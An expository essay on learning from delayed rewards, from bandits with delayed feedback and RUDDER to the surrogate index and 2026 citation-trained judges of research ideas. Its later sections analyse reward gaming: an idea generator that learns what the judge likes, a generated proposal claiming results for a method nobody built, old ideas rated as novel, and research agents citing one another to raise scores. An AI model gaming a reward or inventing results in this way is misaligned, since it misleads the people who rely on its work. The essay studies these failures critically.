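The simplest model of learning by trial and error is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and gets a reward that varies by chance around that arm's average. In research, the arms might be kinds of ideas, such as new optimizers and new network designs. The learner doesn't know the averages, so it has to use some of its choices to estimate them. Its regret is how much less reward it gets than it would by always choosing the best arm.

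When feedback is late, the learner has to keep choosing before it sees the results of earlier choices. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay adds a term to the regret in stochastic problems, where each arm's probabilities stay fixed, but multiplies the regret in adversarial problems, where rewards can follow any pattern, including one chosen by an opponent.

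If regret without delay is the square root of the number of choices, it is 100 after 10,000 choices. If each result then arrives 99 choices late, the guaranteed limit on regret, ignoring constants, rises to about 200 in the stochastic problem and to 1,000 in the adversarial one. The bounds that *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) lists as the best known follow the same pattern. With stochastic rewards, the extra regret depends on how many results are missing at a time and doesn't keep growing as the learner makes more choices.

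This is reassuring only if the learner runs much longer than the delay. Losing ten years matters little over a thousand, but if a research agent has to be useful within five years, final results that take ten years will arrive too late.

Some results may never arrive. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) proved in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* that if the delay is unrelated to the reward, a learner can lose half of its results forever and only about double its regret. The relationship between delay and reward matters a great deal, though, and in research the two are probably related.

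### Few outcomes and a lot of noise

A learner whose results take ten years can complete only five rounds of trying, seeing and adjusting in fifty years. It can try many ideas in each round, but their outcomes aren't independent, because whole fields rise and fall together. If any two of $n$ outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as informative as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

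independent outcomes. With 1,000 ideas and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 10. Comparing ideas from the same field and year removes much of the shared movement. This helps to rank ideas within a field but gives no help in choosing the field.

Each outcome also becomes noisier as the wait gets longer, because more unrelated events affect it. Suppose good ideas end up 1 unit ahead of ordinary ones on average, and each year adds an independent random shock with a standard deviation of 1. After one year, 8 ideas of each type are enough for the average difference to be twice its standard error. After 16 years, the same ratio requires 128 of each.

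AI agents have the same problem on tasks that take minutes or hours, because the number of steps matters however quickly the agent takes them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models published between January 2024 and July 2026, estimates that in a task with 100 turns and one pass-or-fail result at the end, the signal about each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a task with one turn.

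Discounting reduces this noise by giving less weight to distant rewards, but it also reduces the reward for ideas that take years to prove useful. At a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a reward 16 years away counts for $0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$ of its value. An idea rewarded after 16 years must therefore be worth almost five times as much as one rewarded after a year to count equally. Recognition of convolutional networks came 23 years after LeCun's demonstration, so this discount would have cut their reward to 0.09 of its value. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 16 years away keeps 85 percent of its value, but the noise from those 16 years also counts almost in full.

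Some discounting is reasonable, because a useful method is worth more now than later, and somebody else might have found it in the meantime. But engineers often choose the discount factor to make training stable, and a factor chosen for that reason shouldn't determine how much society values progress in 2045.

### Who earned the reward?

In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner knows which choice produced each reward. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that sees only the total of the rewards arriving in each round, to which any of its past choices could have contributed. If the learner knows the average delay, its regret is still almost the same as with labelled rewards.

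In this method, the learner chooses one arm many times in a row, for much longer than the typical delay, so that most of the rewards arriving in that period come from that arm. After comparing the arms, the learner ignores the rewards from a buffer period, because some of them come from earlier choices. Pike-Burke and colleagues say the task "would be hopeless in a passive learning setting", where the learner couldn't arrange its choices this way. A system that learns from the history of science is passive in this sense. To copy the method, an entire field would have to work on one idea for a few decades and then on another.

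Historical records can be consistent with opposite conclusions. Zhang proves this with a small example, adapted here to research. Suppose a laboratory uses method A whenever it has a certain chip and method B whenever it doesn't, nobody records which chip it had, and every project succeeds. A might always work while B fails on that chip, in which case A is better on average. Or B might always work while A fails without the chip, in which case B is better on average. Both cases produce identical records, so more records of the same kind would never show which method is better.

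Researchers can compare two methods in a training run by trying both from the same starting conditions, as in the 2015 experiments that removed parts of the LSTM one at a time. They can't restore the starting conditions of a whole field to make the same comparison.

Delay alone doesn't cause these problems. If every result arrived overnight, people would still have to divide the credit for a language model among its algorithm, chips and data. Pignatelli and colleagues also distinguish delayed rewards from sparse ones, which many papers confuse. Rewards are delayed if they come long after the actions that earned them, and sparse if very few actions affect the outcome. If only 2 percent of ideas are important, faster results won't make important ideas more common. No method of assigning credit can help with a good idea that nobody has tried, because there is no success to learn from.

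### A field that has changed by the time the reward arrives

The stochastic results require the arms to stay the same. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) considers arms that change. If conditions change abruptly every ten years and results take ten years to arrive, each result reflects conditions that no longer exist, and learning is impossible. Machine learning may have come close to this. A learner that waited until 2005 for its final results on the ideas of 1990 might well have concluded that networks with many layers were not worth pursuing, a few years before they became the dominant approach to speech and image recognition.

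Early signals can get around this problem if their connection to the final reward is stable. Vernade and colleagues give the example of a service that recommends books. Each book's popularity changes constantly, but the chance that someone who downloads it will read it may stay about the same. The service can then learn that chance slowly from old data and track downloads day by day.

Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, showed that early signals improve the guaranteed regret if they lead to the final loss with fixed probabilities and there are fewer possible signals than rounds of delay. With 10 arms, 5 possible signals and a delay of 120 rounds, their formula gives about a third of the regret that a learner would have without the signals, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the connection between signals and losses can change arbitrarily, the signals don't improve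 the guarantee.

For research ideas, the connection is probably somewhere in between. An idea that several independent groups reproduce at increasing scale will likely go on to be useful, and this was probably as true in 1995 as it is now. Citation counts are a less stable signal. Ten citations in the first year are weaker evidence of importance than they used to be, because there are many more papers now and authors cite newer work.

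### Waiting for the end or learning from a guess

Reinforcement learning has two basic ways to estimate how good a situation is. One of them, Monte Carlo learning, waits until the end, records the return, and averages the returns from every time the learner was in that situation. The average is right in the long run, but each return includes all the luck along the way.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait for the end. After each step, it compares its old estimate with its estimate for the new situation and moves the old one closer:

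$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big]$$

Here $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the estimated values of the old and new situations, $r$ is any reward received on the way, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the learner believes that an idea with one good small experiment has a 10 percent chance of becoming important, and that an idea another group has reproduced has a 30 percent chance. When another group reproduces an idea of the first kind, TD learning with $\alpha = 0.1$ and no discounting raises the first estimate from 10 to 12 percent, years before anyone knows whether the idea is important.

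TD learning avoids most of the noise, but any error in the 30 percent estimate spreads to the 10 percent one. TD learning can also be slow. If every estimate starts at zero, the first success changes only the estimate for the stage just before it, and the next success can change the estimate one stage earlier. With 16 stages, the estimate for a new idea doesn't change until the sixteenth success. Variants of TD learning update the earlier estimates faster, though they tend to give the most credit to whatever happened last.

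### RUDDER

In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct a wrong estimate can grow exponentially with the number of steps the reward is delayed. They also proved that in Monte Carlo learning, the number of situations whose estimates become noisier can grow exponentially with the delay. They proposed moving the reward from the end of the sequence to the steps that produced it.

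RUDDER trains an LSTM to read a complete sequence of situations and actions and predict the final return at every step. (Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, is also one of RUDDER's inventors.) The reward for each step is the change in the prediction. In the following invented example, the final return is 1.

| Event | Predicted final value | Reward for this step |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody proposes the idea | 0.02 | 0.02 |
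| A small experiment works | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Two other groups can't reproduce it | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| A fourth group finds the missing ingredient | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| It works at large scale | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Everybody uses it | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The rewards add up to 1, so this method also divides shared credit. The person who proposed the idea gets only 0.02, because most proposals that looked like this one led nowhere. If the eventual benefit is worth a billion dollars, that share is still $20 million, available on the day of the proposal.

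Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that moving rewards around in this way doesn't change which policies are best, provided that the total for each sequence stays the same. A poor division of the reward may slow learning down, but the right answer remains the right answer. They also proved that the ideal reward for a step is the change in expected return:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}] = q(s_t, a_t) - q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

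where $q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. With this division, no expected reward remains in the future, so the learner can judge an action by its average immediate reward.

"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" tested its method, RUDDER, on three artificial tasks. In one, only the first two of 20 moves matter. The best pair of moves loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end, while every other pair gains 50 immediately and nothing later. The best pair is like a good idea that looks bad early. On all three tasks, RUDDER learned significantly faster than every method it was compared with, and its advantage grew with the delay.

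The results on 52 Atari video games were less decisive. RUDDER learned faster than a standard method on 32 games and slower on 20, and its final score was higher on 29 and lower on 23. If the two methods were equally good, RUDDER would still score higher on 29 or more games by chance about a quarter of the time. The improvement was clearer on four games with long delays. Bowling, for example, gives a reward only at the end, and RUDDER moved that reward to the actions that steered the ball. Each score came from three random seeds, which is few given how much seeds affected the results of Henderson and colleagues.

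Later methods divide the return differently. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), one of them gives every step an equal share. Minsky had expected this to work only if the steps were nearly independent. The problem remains open even for short tasks. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another compromise, mixing credit for the whole task with credit for single steps.

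RUDDER is hard to apply to research ideas mainly because it learns from complete sequences. An Atari game ends within minutes and the program can play thousands of them, but the history of backpropagation spans more than forty years. RUDDER's guarantee about the best policies also depends on a final correction for any error in its predictions. Until the sequence ends, nobody can calculate that correction, so the agent keeps the reward based on those predictions, including any error.

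### Unrecognised ideas as censored outcomes

Most histories of ideas in a training set will be incomplete, and a common mistake is to treat a reward that hasn't arrived yet as zero. Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues (2020) mention an extreme case in *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*. One arm always earns the full reward, but only after an infinite delay, and another arm never earns anything. If the learner counts missing rewards as zero, the best possible arm and the worst have identical records.

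An invented example illustrates the errors at realistic delays. Suppose that 2 percent of ideas are important, and that within three years the field celebrates 40 percent of the important ideas and 3 percent of the ordinary ones. An engineer trains an agent on 10,000 ideas and rewards those celebrated by year three.

| | Rewarded | Not rewarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 80 | 120 | 200 |
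| Ordinary | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 374 | 9,626 | 10,000 |

The three-year label misses 60 percent of the important ideas, and only about 21 percent of the ideas it rewards are important (80 of 374). It is correct for about 96 percent of all ideas, but calling every idea ordinary would be correct for about 98 percent.

The label still contains useful information. Early celebration raises the chance that an idea is important from 2 percent to 21 percent, while its absence lowers the chance only to 1.2 percent. Training on targets of 1 and 0 wrongly treats these outcomes as settled. An engineer who treats the missing outcomes as censored would instead use targets of about 0.21 and 0.012, and revise them as more years pass. If the field has recognised 80 percent of the important ideas by year ten and half of the celebrated ordinary ones have faded, about 52 percent of the ideas celebrated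 at that point will be important.

This correction requires knowing how long recognition takes, and the delay may differ between kinds of ideas. Suppose the 10,000 ideas are split into two equal groups, each with 100 important ones. The first group runs well on existing computers, and the field recognises 70 of its important ideas within three years. The second needs better computers, and the field recognises 10 of its important ideas in that time. The overall recognition rate is still 40 percent. Celebrated ordinary ideas also earn rewards, which brings the totals to 217 for the first group and 157 for the second. The agent will learn to prefer the first group, although the two are equally good.

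Lancewicki and colleagues studied this case, in which the delay depends on the reward. The results that have arrived so far are then a biased sample, which can make one arm look better than it is and another look worse, so the best arm may not look best. Their algorithm allows for the bias by widening its margins of error, and the extra reward it loses because of the delay depends on how long almost all of the results take to arrive. If the average rewards of two arms differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, "almost all" means 95 percent. If 2 percent of one kind of idea and 4 percent of another are important, the difference is only 0.02, and "almost all" means 99.5 percent. They also prove that no algorithm can entirely avoid this kind of loss in the worst case. When delay is unrelated to reward, the learner needs only about half of the results.

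### The surrogate index

Economists and medical researchers often have to judge a treatment before its final outcome is available. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures, called surrogates, into one prediction of the late outcome. They use two data sets. The older one contains the early measures and the final outcome, and the newer one contains the treatment and the early measures. The surrogate index is the average final outcome, in the older data, of people with the same early measures and background:

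$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\; X = x\,]$$

where $Y$ is the final outcome, $S$ the early measures and $X$ the background characteristics. The researchers calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment and compare the treated and untreated groups.

In research, the treatment might be a new method of choosing ideas. Suppose that, among old ideas, each independent replication in the first two years predicts 30 more research groups using the idea after ten years, and each percentage point of benchmark improvement predicts 5 more. If the new method's ideas average 0.5 more replications and 2 points more improvement, the index predicts 25 more groups per idea. The weights come from past outcomes, so nobody has to guess them.

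Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from early employment there and data from three other sites. With six quarters of data, the prediction came close to the measured effect on employment over nine years. Its standard error was also 35 percent smaller than with the full nine years of results. A good surrogate can therefore give a more precise estimate than waiting, because it leaves out chance variation in the later years.

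The method depends on a strong assumption called surrogacy, which is that the treatment affects the final outcome only through the early measures. Two ideas with the same early measures must therefore have the same expected final outcome, however somebody came up with them. The method also assumes comparability, which means that the old relationship between early measures and final outcomes still holds. Researchers can't test either assumption with only these two data sets, because neither contains both the treatment and the final outcome. Athey and colleagues could test them for job training only because they had the hidden results.

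An idea that looks poor early violates the surrogacy assumption. If 1 percent of past ideas with bad small-scale results became important, the index gives every new idea with such results a value of 0.01. Suppose an agent has learned to find methods whose advantage appears only at large scale, and 30 percent of its proposals will eventually become important. All of them do badly in small tests, so the index values each at 0.01, a thirtieth of its true expected value. The index would also rate this agent below one that proposes mediocre ideas with good early results.

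Athey and colleagues illustrate the opposite error with clickbait. In data on informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy, so clicks look like a good surrogate for sales. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks without creating interest in the product. An agent that learns to improve the early measures would likewise raise them without improving the outcome they are meant to predict.

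Better early measures reduce both errors. Measuring time spent on the website as well as clicks would expose much of the clickbait, and measuring how an idea's results change across several model sizes could reveal some of the late bloomers. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of surrogates that have predicted long-term effects in several studies. Building one for machine learning would mean going back to old ideas and recording what people could have measured at the time.

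A learner can also use early measures without assuming that they fully capture the eventual reward. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) describe a system for recommending new podcasts on Spotify, where the goal is listening over the following 60 days. The system uses each day of listening to update its estimate of the 60-day total and of the uncertainty in that total, and it keeps trying podcasts whose value is still uncertain. In a large experiment on real users, it did significantly better than a system without the daily updates.

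Their theory also measures how much information the early data give about the final reward. If they give none, the learner does no better than with ordinary delayed feedback. The system learned the connection between early data and final reward from complete listening histories, which are easy to collect in 60 days. Spotify can observe twelve consecutive 60-day periods in two years, but for research ideas that take ten years to be recognized, twelve consecutive periods would take 120 years.

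### Value functions and research taste

TD learning, RUDDER and the surrogate index all replace a late outcome with a prediction of it, based on what can be observed now. In reinforcement learning, a function that makes this prediction is called a value function. Pignatelli and colleagues describe values as turning "a signal dependent on the future into one dependent only on the present". A researcher with good taste makes a similar prediction when hearing a proposal.

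Choosing well also requires a comparison with the alternatives, which reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = q(s,a) - v(s)$$

Here $v(s)$ is the expected return from choosing as usual in situation $s$, and $q(s,a)$ is the expected return after choosing $a$ in that situation. A project with an expected value of 4 is a poor choice for a laboratory whose usual projects are worth 5, but an excellent one for a laboratory whose usual projects are worth 1. In these terms, research taste is the ability to estimate an idea's advantage before anyone has tried it.

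An engineer can check a value function by collecting all the ideas it gave a 10 percent chance of success and seeing whether about 10 percent of them succeeded. With 100 such ideas, the observed share has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the engineer can distinguish a success rate of 10 percent from 20 percent but not from 12 percent.

For some tasks, engineers can train a value function without waiting years for outcomes. Zhang describes Math-Shepherd, which has a model complete a partly finished solution to a mathematics problem many times. A step gets a good score if enough of the completions reach the right answer. The same method could work for short research projects. Engineers could start 20 copies of an agent from the same half-finished project and count how many get a useful result by the end of the week. This would produce many independent outcomes under the same conditions,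 but it would measure value only over a week. Testing whether taste learned this way carries over to ideas that take ten years would require following ideas for ten years.

Even a perfect record of the past is limited, because the value of an action depends on what happens next. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that picking up a key is worthless if the agent never opens the door. Similarly, the value of a research idea depends on who is available to develop it. An idea that needed 10,000 tedious experiments was a poor choice for a doctoral student in 1995 but could be a good one for a large team of AI agents. Until somebody retrained it on newer outcomes, a value function trained on the history of machine learning would estimate what ideas were worth when people had to do all the work.

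## Can citations teach an AI system which ideas matter?

Nobody knows which ideas from 2026 will matter in 2045, but citation databases hold a rough record of what became of ideas from 2005. If important papers share features that a careful reader could have noticed on the day of publication, a model could learn those features from old papers and look for them in new ones.

The training data are also cheap and plentiful. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) estimates that a language model can summarise the ideas in 100,000 papers for about $75.

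In 2026, three groups built AI systems trained on citations. These systems predict citations better than most general-purpose language models do, but whether they recognise important ideas is much less certain. Citations are an imperfect measure of importance, and the cleanest tests so far cover only the first year or two after a paper is published.

### Learning from pairs of papers

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv through 2024 and formed 720,341 pairs, matched by subfield and date. One paper in each pair had to lead the other by at least 8 citations and at least 30 percent. About 83 percent of the pairs came from physics and about 10 percent from computer science.

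Scientific Judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. During training, it answers each question eight times. An answer earns 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 otherwise, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that score above the average of the eight. Training doesn't include a list of what makes a paper important, so the model has to develop its own criteria, which may be good or bad.

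The tests presented each pair to the judge twice, once in each order, and gave credit only if both answers were correct. Random guessing would score 25 percent. The best judge, trained from the open model Qwen3-30B, scored 82.7 percent on 1,000 pairs from the same years as the training data, up from 69.7 percent before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, training raised the judge's score from 71.7 to 83.1 percent.

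These pairs are easier to judge than many real choices. The more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and it led by at least 32 citations in computer science and physics and at least 12 in other fields. A researcher choosing between two good projects usually faces a smaller difference.

The judge never sees the authors' names, but it might infer from the topic or style that a paper comes from a famous laboratory. Tong and colleagues tested this on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor, and on 245 pairs with closely related topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the judge must have learned something besides who is famous and which broad topics are popular.

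### A window of months

Tong and colleagues define impact over all future years, but they counted the citations of the 2025 papers on 22 July 2026, when the oldest had been out for about 19 months and the newest for about 7. LSTM won its first contests 12 years after its main publication. A 2025 idea that took as long to succeed could appear in this test only as the losing paper, and the judge would get credit for rejecting it. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers get few citations at first and become highly influential later, and suggest modelling how citations change over time.

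The training labels capture late recognition better than the test does. They use total citations, so the label for a 2005 paper covers about twenty years, and a paper that drew few citations until its twelfth year can still win its pair. The judge may therefore have learned something about such papers, but its score on 2025 papers can't show whether it did.

Even a longer test could hide a judge's failure on papers that took off late if it reported only average accuracy. If such a paper is the better one in 4 of every 100 pairs, a judge that gets all 4 wrong can still score 96 percent.

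How much this matters depends on how many important ideas start slowly. Dey and colleagues found that about 6 or 7 percent of the well-cited computer science papers in their data gained citations slowly in their first decade. The share that started slowly in the first 18 months is probably much larger. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers tend to gain their citations late, so the slow starters may also include many of the ideas that a research agent would be most useful for finding.

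### Five classes and popular topics

Kale and colleagues object that a judge comparing papers with different aims may only learn which topics are popular. They took about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and had a language model reduce each one to a research goal and a description of the idea, without the results. They then divided each paper's citations by its age in years and sorted the papers into five classes.

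| Class | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per year | up to 0.32 | 0.32 to 5 | 5 to 15 | 15 to 40 | 40 or more |

The reward model classified 48.0 percent of the test ideas correctly, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5. Always choosing the most common class would have been correct for about 21 percent. The reward model's prediction was at most one class off for 90.6 percent of the ideas.

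Dividing citations by a paper's age makes old and new papers easier to compare, but it doesn't remove the delay, so a paper's class still depends on when the engineers count. The invented paper gathers 2 citations a year for ten years and 200 a year after that. It would be classed as "low" after three years, when it averages 2 citations a year, and "very high" after fifteen, when it averages 68.

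Kale and colleagues didn't split their data by time either. They kept the same mix of years and classes in the training and test sets, so the model had to classify papers from 2010 after learning from papers from 2024 and seeing which topics later took off. The 48.0 percent measures how well the model classifies papers when it has already seen later ones, which is easier than forecasting.

Topics clearly carry much of the information. A simple statistical model based on word frequencies put 34.5 percent of the papers in the right class from the research goal alone, and adding the idea raised this to 36.2 percent. Always naming the most common class would get 21 percent right, so the goal alone accounts for almost nine tenths of the simple model's improvement over that baseline. The full reward model may make better use of the idea, and comparing it with a version trained only on goals would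 show how much.

Popularity is least useful when a field changes direction, which is when good judgement would help most. A judge that followed researchers' interest would have rightly favoured deep networks in 2010 but wrongly rejected them in 1998. Choosing a topic that many people will soon need may be part of research taste, but popularity doesn't help an agent that already has a goal and must choose between ways of reaching it.

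### Judging proposals instead of papers

An abstract describes finished work and often says how well the method did, but someone choosing a project has only a proposal. To test judges on proposals, *IdeaReward* used a language model to rewrite each paper as an anonymous plan with a title, question, motivation, method and list of experiments. The model removed the results and replaced the names of new methods with descriptions.

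The test included 827 citation-based pairs of AI papers released between January 2025 and July 2026. The papers in each pair had very similar topics and came out within three months of each other. The winner had at least 30 citations and at least twice the loser's citations per day.

The judge from Tong and colleagues picked the winner in 60.6 percent of these pairs. This was the best result among 23 existing evaluators, slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 at 58.8 percent, but far below 83.1 percent. On pairs based on peer reviews, the judge scored 51.6 percent, about the same as guessing. A new model, also called IdeaReward, reached 72.4 percent on the citation pairs. Its developers trained it on 19,670 pairs based on reviews, citations and artificial comparisons. The papers behind the citation pairs came out between January 2020 and January 2025.

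The three headline scores come from very different tests.

| | Tong and colleagues, 2025 papers | Kale and colleagues | *IdeaReward*, citation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | title, abstract and date | goal and idea, without results | anonymous plan |
| Fields | many sciences | computer science | AI |
| Age of papers when counted | 7 to 19 months | 15 months to 16 years | less than two years |
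| Task | pick one of two, in both orders | pick one of five classes | pick one of two |
| Score from guessing | 25% | about 20% | 50% |
| Best trained model | 83.1% | 48.0% | 72.4% |

Having to judge proposals may not be the only reason the Tong judge scores 22 points lower on the second test. The pairs in that test may also have been closer in topic, and the judge was trained mostly on physics. To use the judge, the researchers also had to join the parts of each plan into an artificial abstract and give every plan the same date. The scoring can't explain the drop, because the both-orders rule makes the first test stricter.

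The plans contain useful information. Two AI researchers read the plans for 50 citation pairs, and their joint choice matched the citations 84 percent of the time. But the papers were already public, so the researchers may have recognised some of the ideas.

### Does the model already know the answer?

A test on old ideas is unfair if the judge has access to how they turned out. Almost any current language model can identify the 2017 Transformer paper as famous, but we can't infer from this whether the model would have picked that paper in 2017.

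In a strict time-split test, a system sees only material from before a date and is scored on how well it predicts what came after. The language model's own training text must end before that date, and so must the papers used to train it as a judge. The citation counts behind the training labels must also date from before then, which is easy to overlook. The training papers of Tong and colleagues end in 2024, but the citation counts appear to date from December 2025 or later. The label for a 2024 paper therefore depends partly on citations made during 2025, which someone making a forecast at the start of that year couldn't have known.

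Some of their judges do meet the first requirement. The Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models came out in 2024, before any of the 2025 test papers. The judges based on the four larger Qwen2.5 models scored 7 to 8 points lower on the 2025 papers than on the main test, and the best of them fell from 81.5 to 73.9 percent. The judges based on Qwen3 models, which came out in mid-2025, had no such drop.

Memory of the test papers probably doesn't explain the difference, because the larger Qwen3 judge still scored 81.4 percent on papers from September to December 2025, after its underlying model was released. Perhaps the newer models' training data covers more of the current topics. If so, a judge's taste starts to go out of date within about a year of the end of its training data. This explanation is tentative, because the two tests had different mixes of fields, and the smallest Qwen2.5 judge and the Llama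 judge did slightly better on the 2025 papers.

One version of the IdeaReward model is also based on Llama 3.1, and it picked the more cited idea in 70.3 percent of the pairs from 2025 and 2026. Llama 3.1's training data can't include any of those papers, so citation-trained models can predict early citations to some extent without having memorized them.

A longer test would be more informative. Engineers could train a language model only on text from before 2015, teach it to judge ideas using citations counted by then, and score its choices among the ideas of 2015 by their citations in 2026. Those ideas include residual networks, which caught on at once, and diffusion models, which took years. None of the projects described here ran such a test. It would require training a language model from scratch, and that model might reason less well than current ones. If it failed to pick diffusion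 models, researchers couldn't be sure whether the cause was the method of training taste or the model's weaker reasoning.

### When the judge becomes the reward

Judging ideas is harder when the verdicts are used as a reward than when they are used in a test, because the system being trained will find and repeat whatever raises its score. To train Scientific Thinker, Tong and colleagues had it propose eight follow-up ideas for each of 4,000 well-cited papers from 2025. Each idea's reward is its share of wins against the other seven, so the best of eight poor ideas can get the same reward as the best of eight good ones.

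After training, a panel of three other language models preferred Thinker's ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5 percent of the time. Tong and colleagues also trained a version using the judge as it was before it had learned from citations, and the panel preferred that version's ideas 73.0 percent of the time. If 50 percent means no improvement, almost three quarters of the gain came without any citation training. With papers from later in 2025 as starting points, the figures were 83.0 and 70.5 percent, so about 60 percent of the gain came without it. Learning from citations helped, but much of the improvement may be skill at writing proposals that language models like. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has carried out the ideas.

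*IdeaReward* tests the Tong judge in a setting closer to this use. In 50 pairs where language models had written both ideas, the judge agreed with human experts 52 percent of the time. With so few pairs, its true agreement rate could easily be 10 points higher, and experts can be wrong about later impact, but a reward that depends on comparing AI-written ideas needs better evidence than this. In another 50 pairs, each with one human idea and one AI-written idea, the judge agreed with the experts only 20 percent of the time.

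Kale and colleagues also trained a generator with their reward model. They used separate sets of papers for the two models, which makes it harder for the generator to exploit examples that the reward model has memorised. Three OpenAI models then compared each generated idea with the idea in the real paper that had the same goal. By majority vote, 51.7 percent of the trained generator's ideas were impactful, up from 30.7 percent before any training. But one evaluator accepted only 19.9 percent of the trained generator's ideas, while another accepted 81.8 percent.

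One of the published examples, a proposal for detecting fake faces, includes the claim that the method achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built it. Kale and colleagues present this idea as one that their evaluation identified as impactful. A single example doesn't show how often the generator invents results, but a judge that only reads text can't check such a claim.

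A generator could also earn rewards by proposing old ideas. *IdeaReward* gave four evaluators 50 ideas from papers published in 2025, and the evaluators rated 42 to 100 percent of the ideas as novel. One system found the original paper for 80 percent of the ideas and still rated every idea novel.

Using the score to choose among existing proposals is safer than training on it, because the generator can't adapt to the judge. The IdeaReward researchers tried this with seven AI-written ideas on each of 60 topics. Human experts preferred the choice made by the researchers' model on 19 topics and GPT-5.5's choice on 11, with 30 ties, so the difference could be due to chance.

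Citations may become less reliable once they are the target. Kale and colleagues warn that people could use such systems to produce ideas for attention and citations instead of scientific value. Engineers could retrain the judge on newer papers, but those papers would partly reflect its earlier scores. If many laboratories use the same judge, more people will work on the ideas it scores highly. Those ideas will then collect more citations, and retraining will confirm the high scores. Research agents that write papers will also choose what to cite, so they could raise each other's scores without anyone intending it.

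### Rewarding ideas that others will have anyway

Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, scored AI-generated ideas by comparing them with papers that researchers published later. Two systems based on the same Llama 3.3 model each proposed 100 ideas on ten AI topics. One could look up papers from before June 2023, and the other got only the name of the topic. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for close matches. Each paper $p$ had an impact score of

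$$h(p) = 0.6\,\hat{c}(p) + 0.4\,v(p)$$

where $\hat{c}$ is its number of citations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $v$ is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea got the score of its best match, or 0 if nothing matched.

The system that could look up papers had an average HindSight score of 0.297, and the other averaged 0.119. A language model rated the two systems' ideas almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10 on average. Among the first system's ideas, those the language model rated as more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores, with a correlation of −0.29. The correlation for the other system was −0.14, which could easily be due to chance.

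Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be true, but HindSight scores would correlate negatively with novelty ratings even if the judge were perfect, because HindSight rewards similarity to papers that other people went on to write. Werbos's 1974 proposal to train neural networks with backpropagation would probably have scored zero, since no known paper like it appeared in the next 30 months. Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias" and considers it an acceptable trade-off for measuring whether ideas anticipate real trends.

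The formula makes the bias stronger because only the best match counts, so an idea on a crowded topic gets more chances. Ideas from the first system matched 9.0 papers on average, and those from the second matched 3.3. If each matching paper had an independent 20 percent chance of appearing at a leading conference, an idea with nine matches would have an 87 percent chance of at least one appearing there, and an idea with three would have a 49 percent chance. Conference acceptance also seems to dominate the scores. The first system's median was 0.403, almost exactly what a paper gets for appearing at a leading conference with hardly any citations.

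If several groups are about to publish an idea, an agent that proposes it adds little to what the field would have learned anyway, though a laboratory might still value being a few months ahead of everyone else. Rewarding an agent for matching those groups' papers is therefore a poor way to train it to find ideas that other people would miss.

HindSight also has a leakage problem. Llama 3.3's knowledge runs to December 2023, six months past the June cutoff, so the model may have been trained on some of the papers it gets credit for anticipating. Jiang describes the six months as a safety margin, but for that the model's knowledge would have to end before the cutoff. The leakage affects the comparison between the two systems less, because both used the same model.

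### Do research agents explore enough?

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, found that research agents don't explore widely to begin with, so a reward for conformity would do more harm than if they did. They used five agent designs and five language models to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. They gave each agent five related papers to start from and told it to propose something novel.

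Tang and Yang measured how different two texts are by converting each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating the distance between the lists. The average distance between AI ideas in the same area was 0.554, or 7.5 percent less than the 0.599 between human papers. The AI ideas were also closer to their starting papers (0.322) than later human papers citing those starting papers were (0.410). About 90 percent of the AI ideas added a method missing from the starting papers, but only 10.5 percent addressed a new research question.

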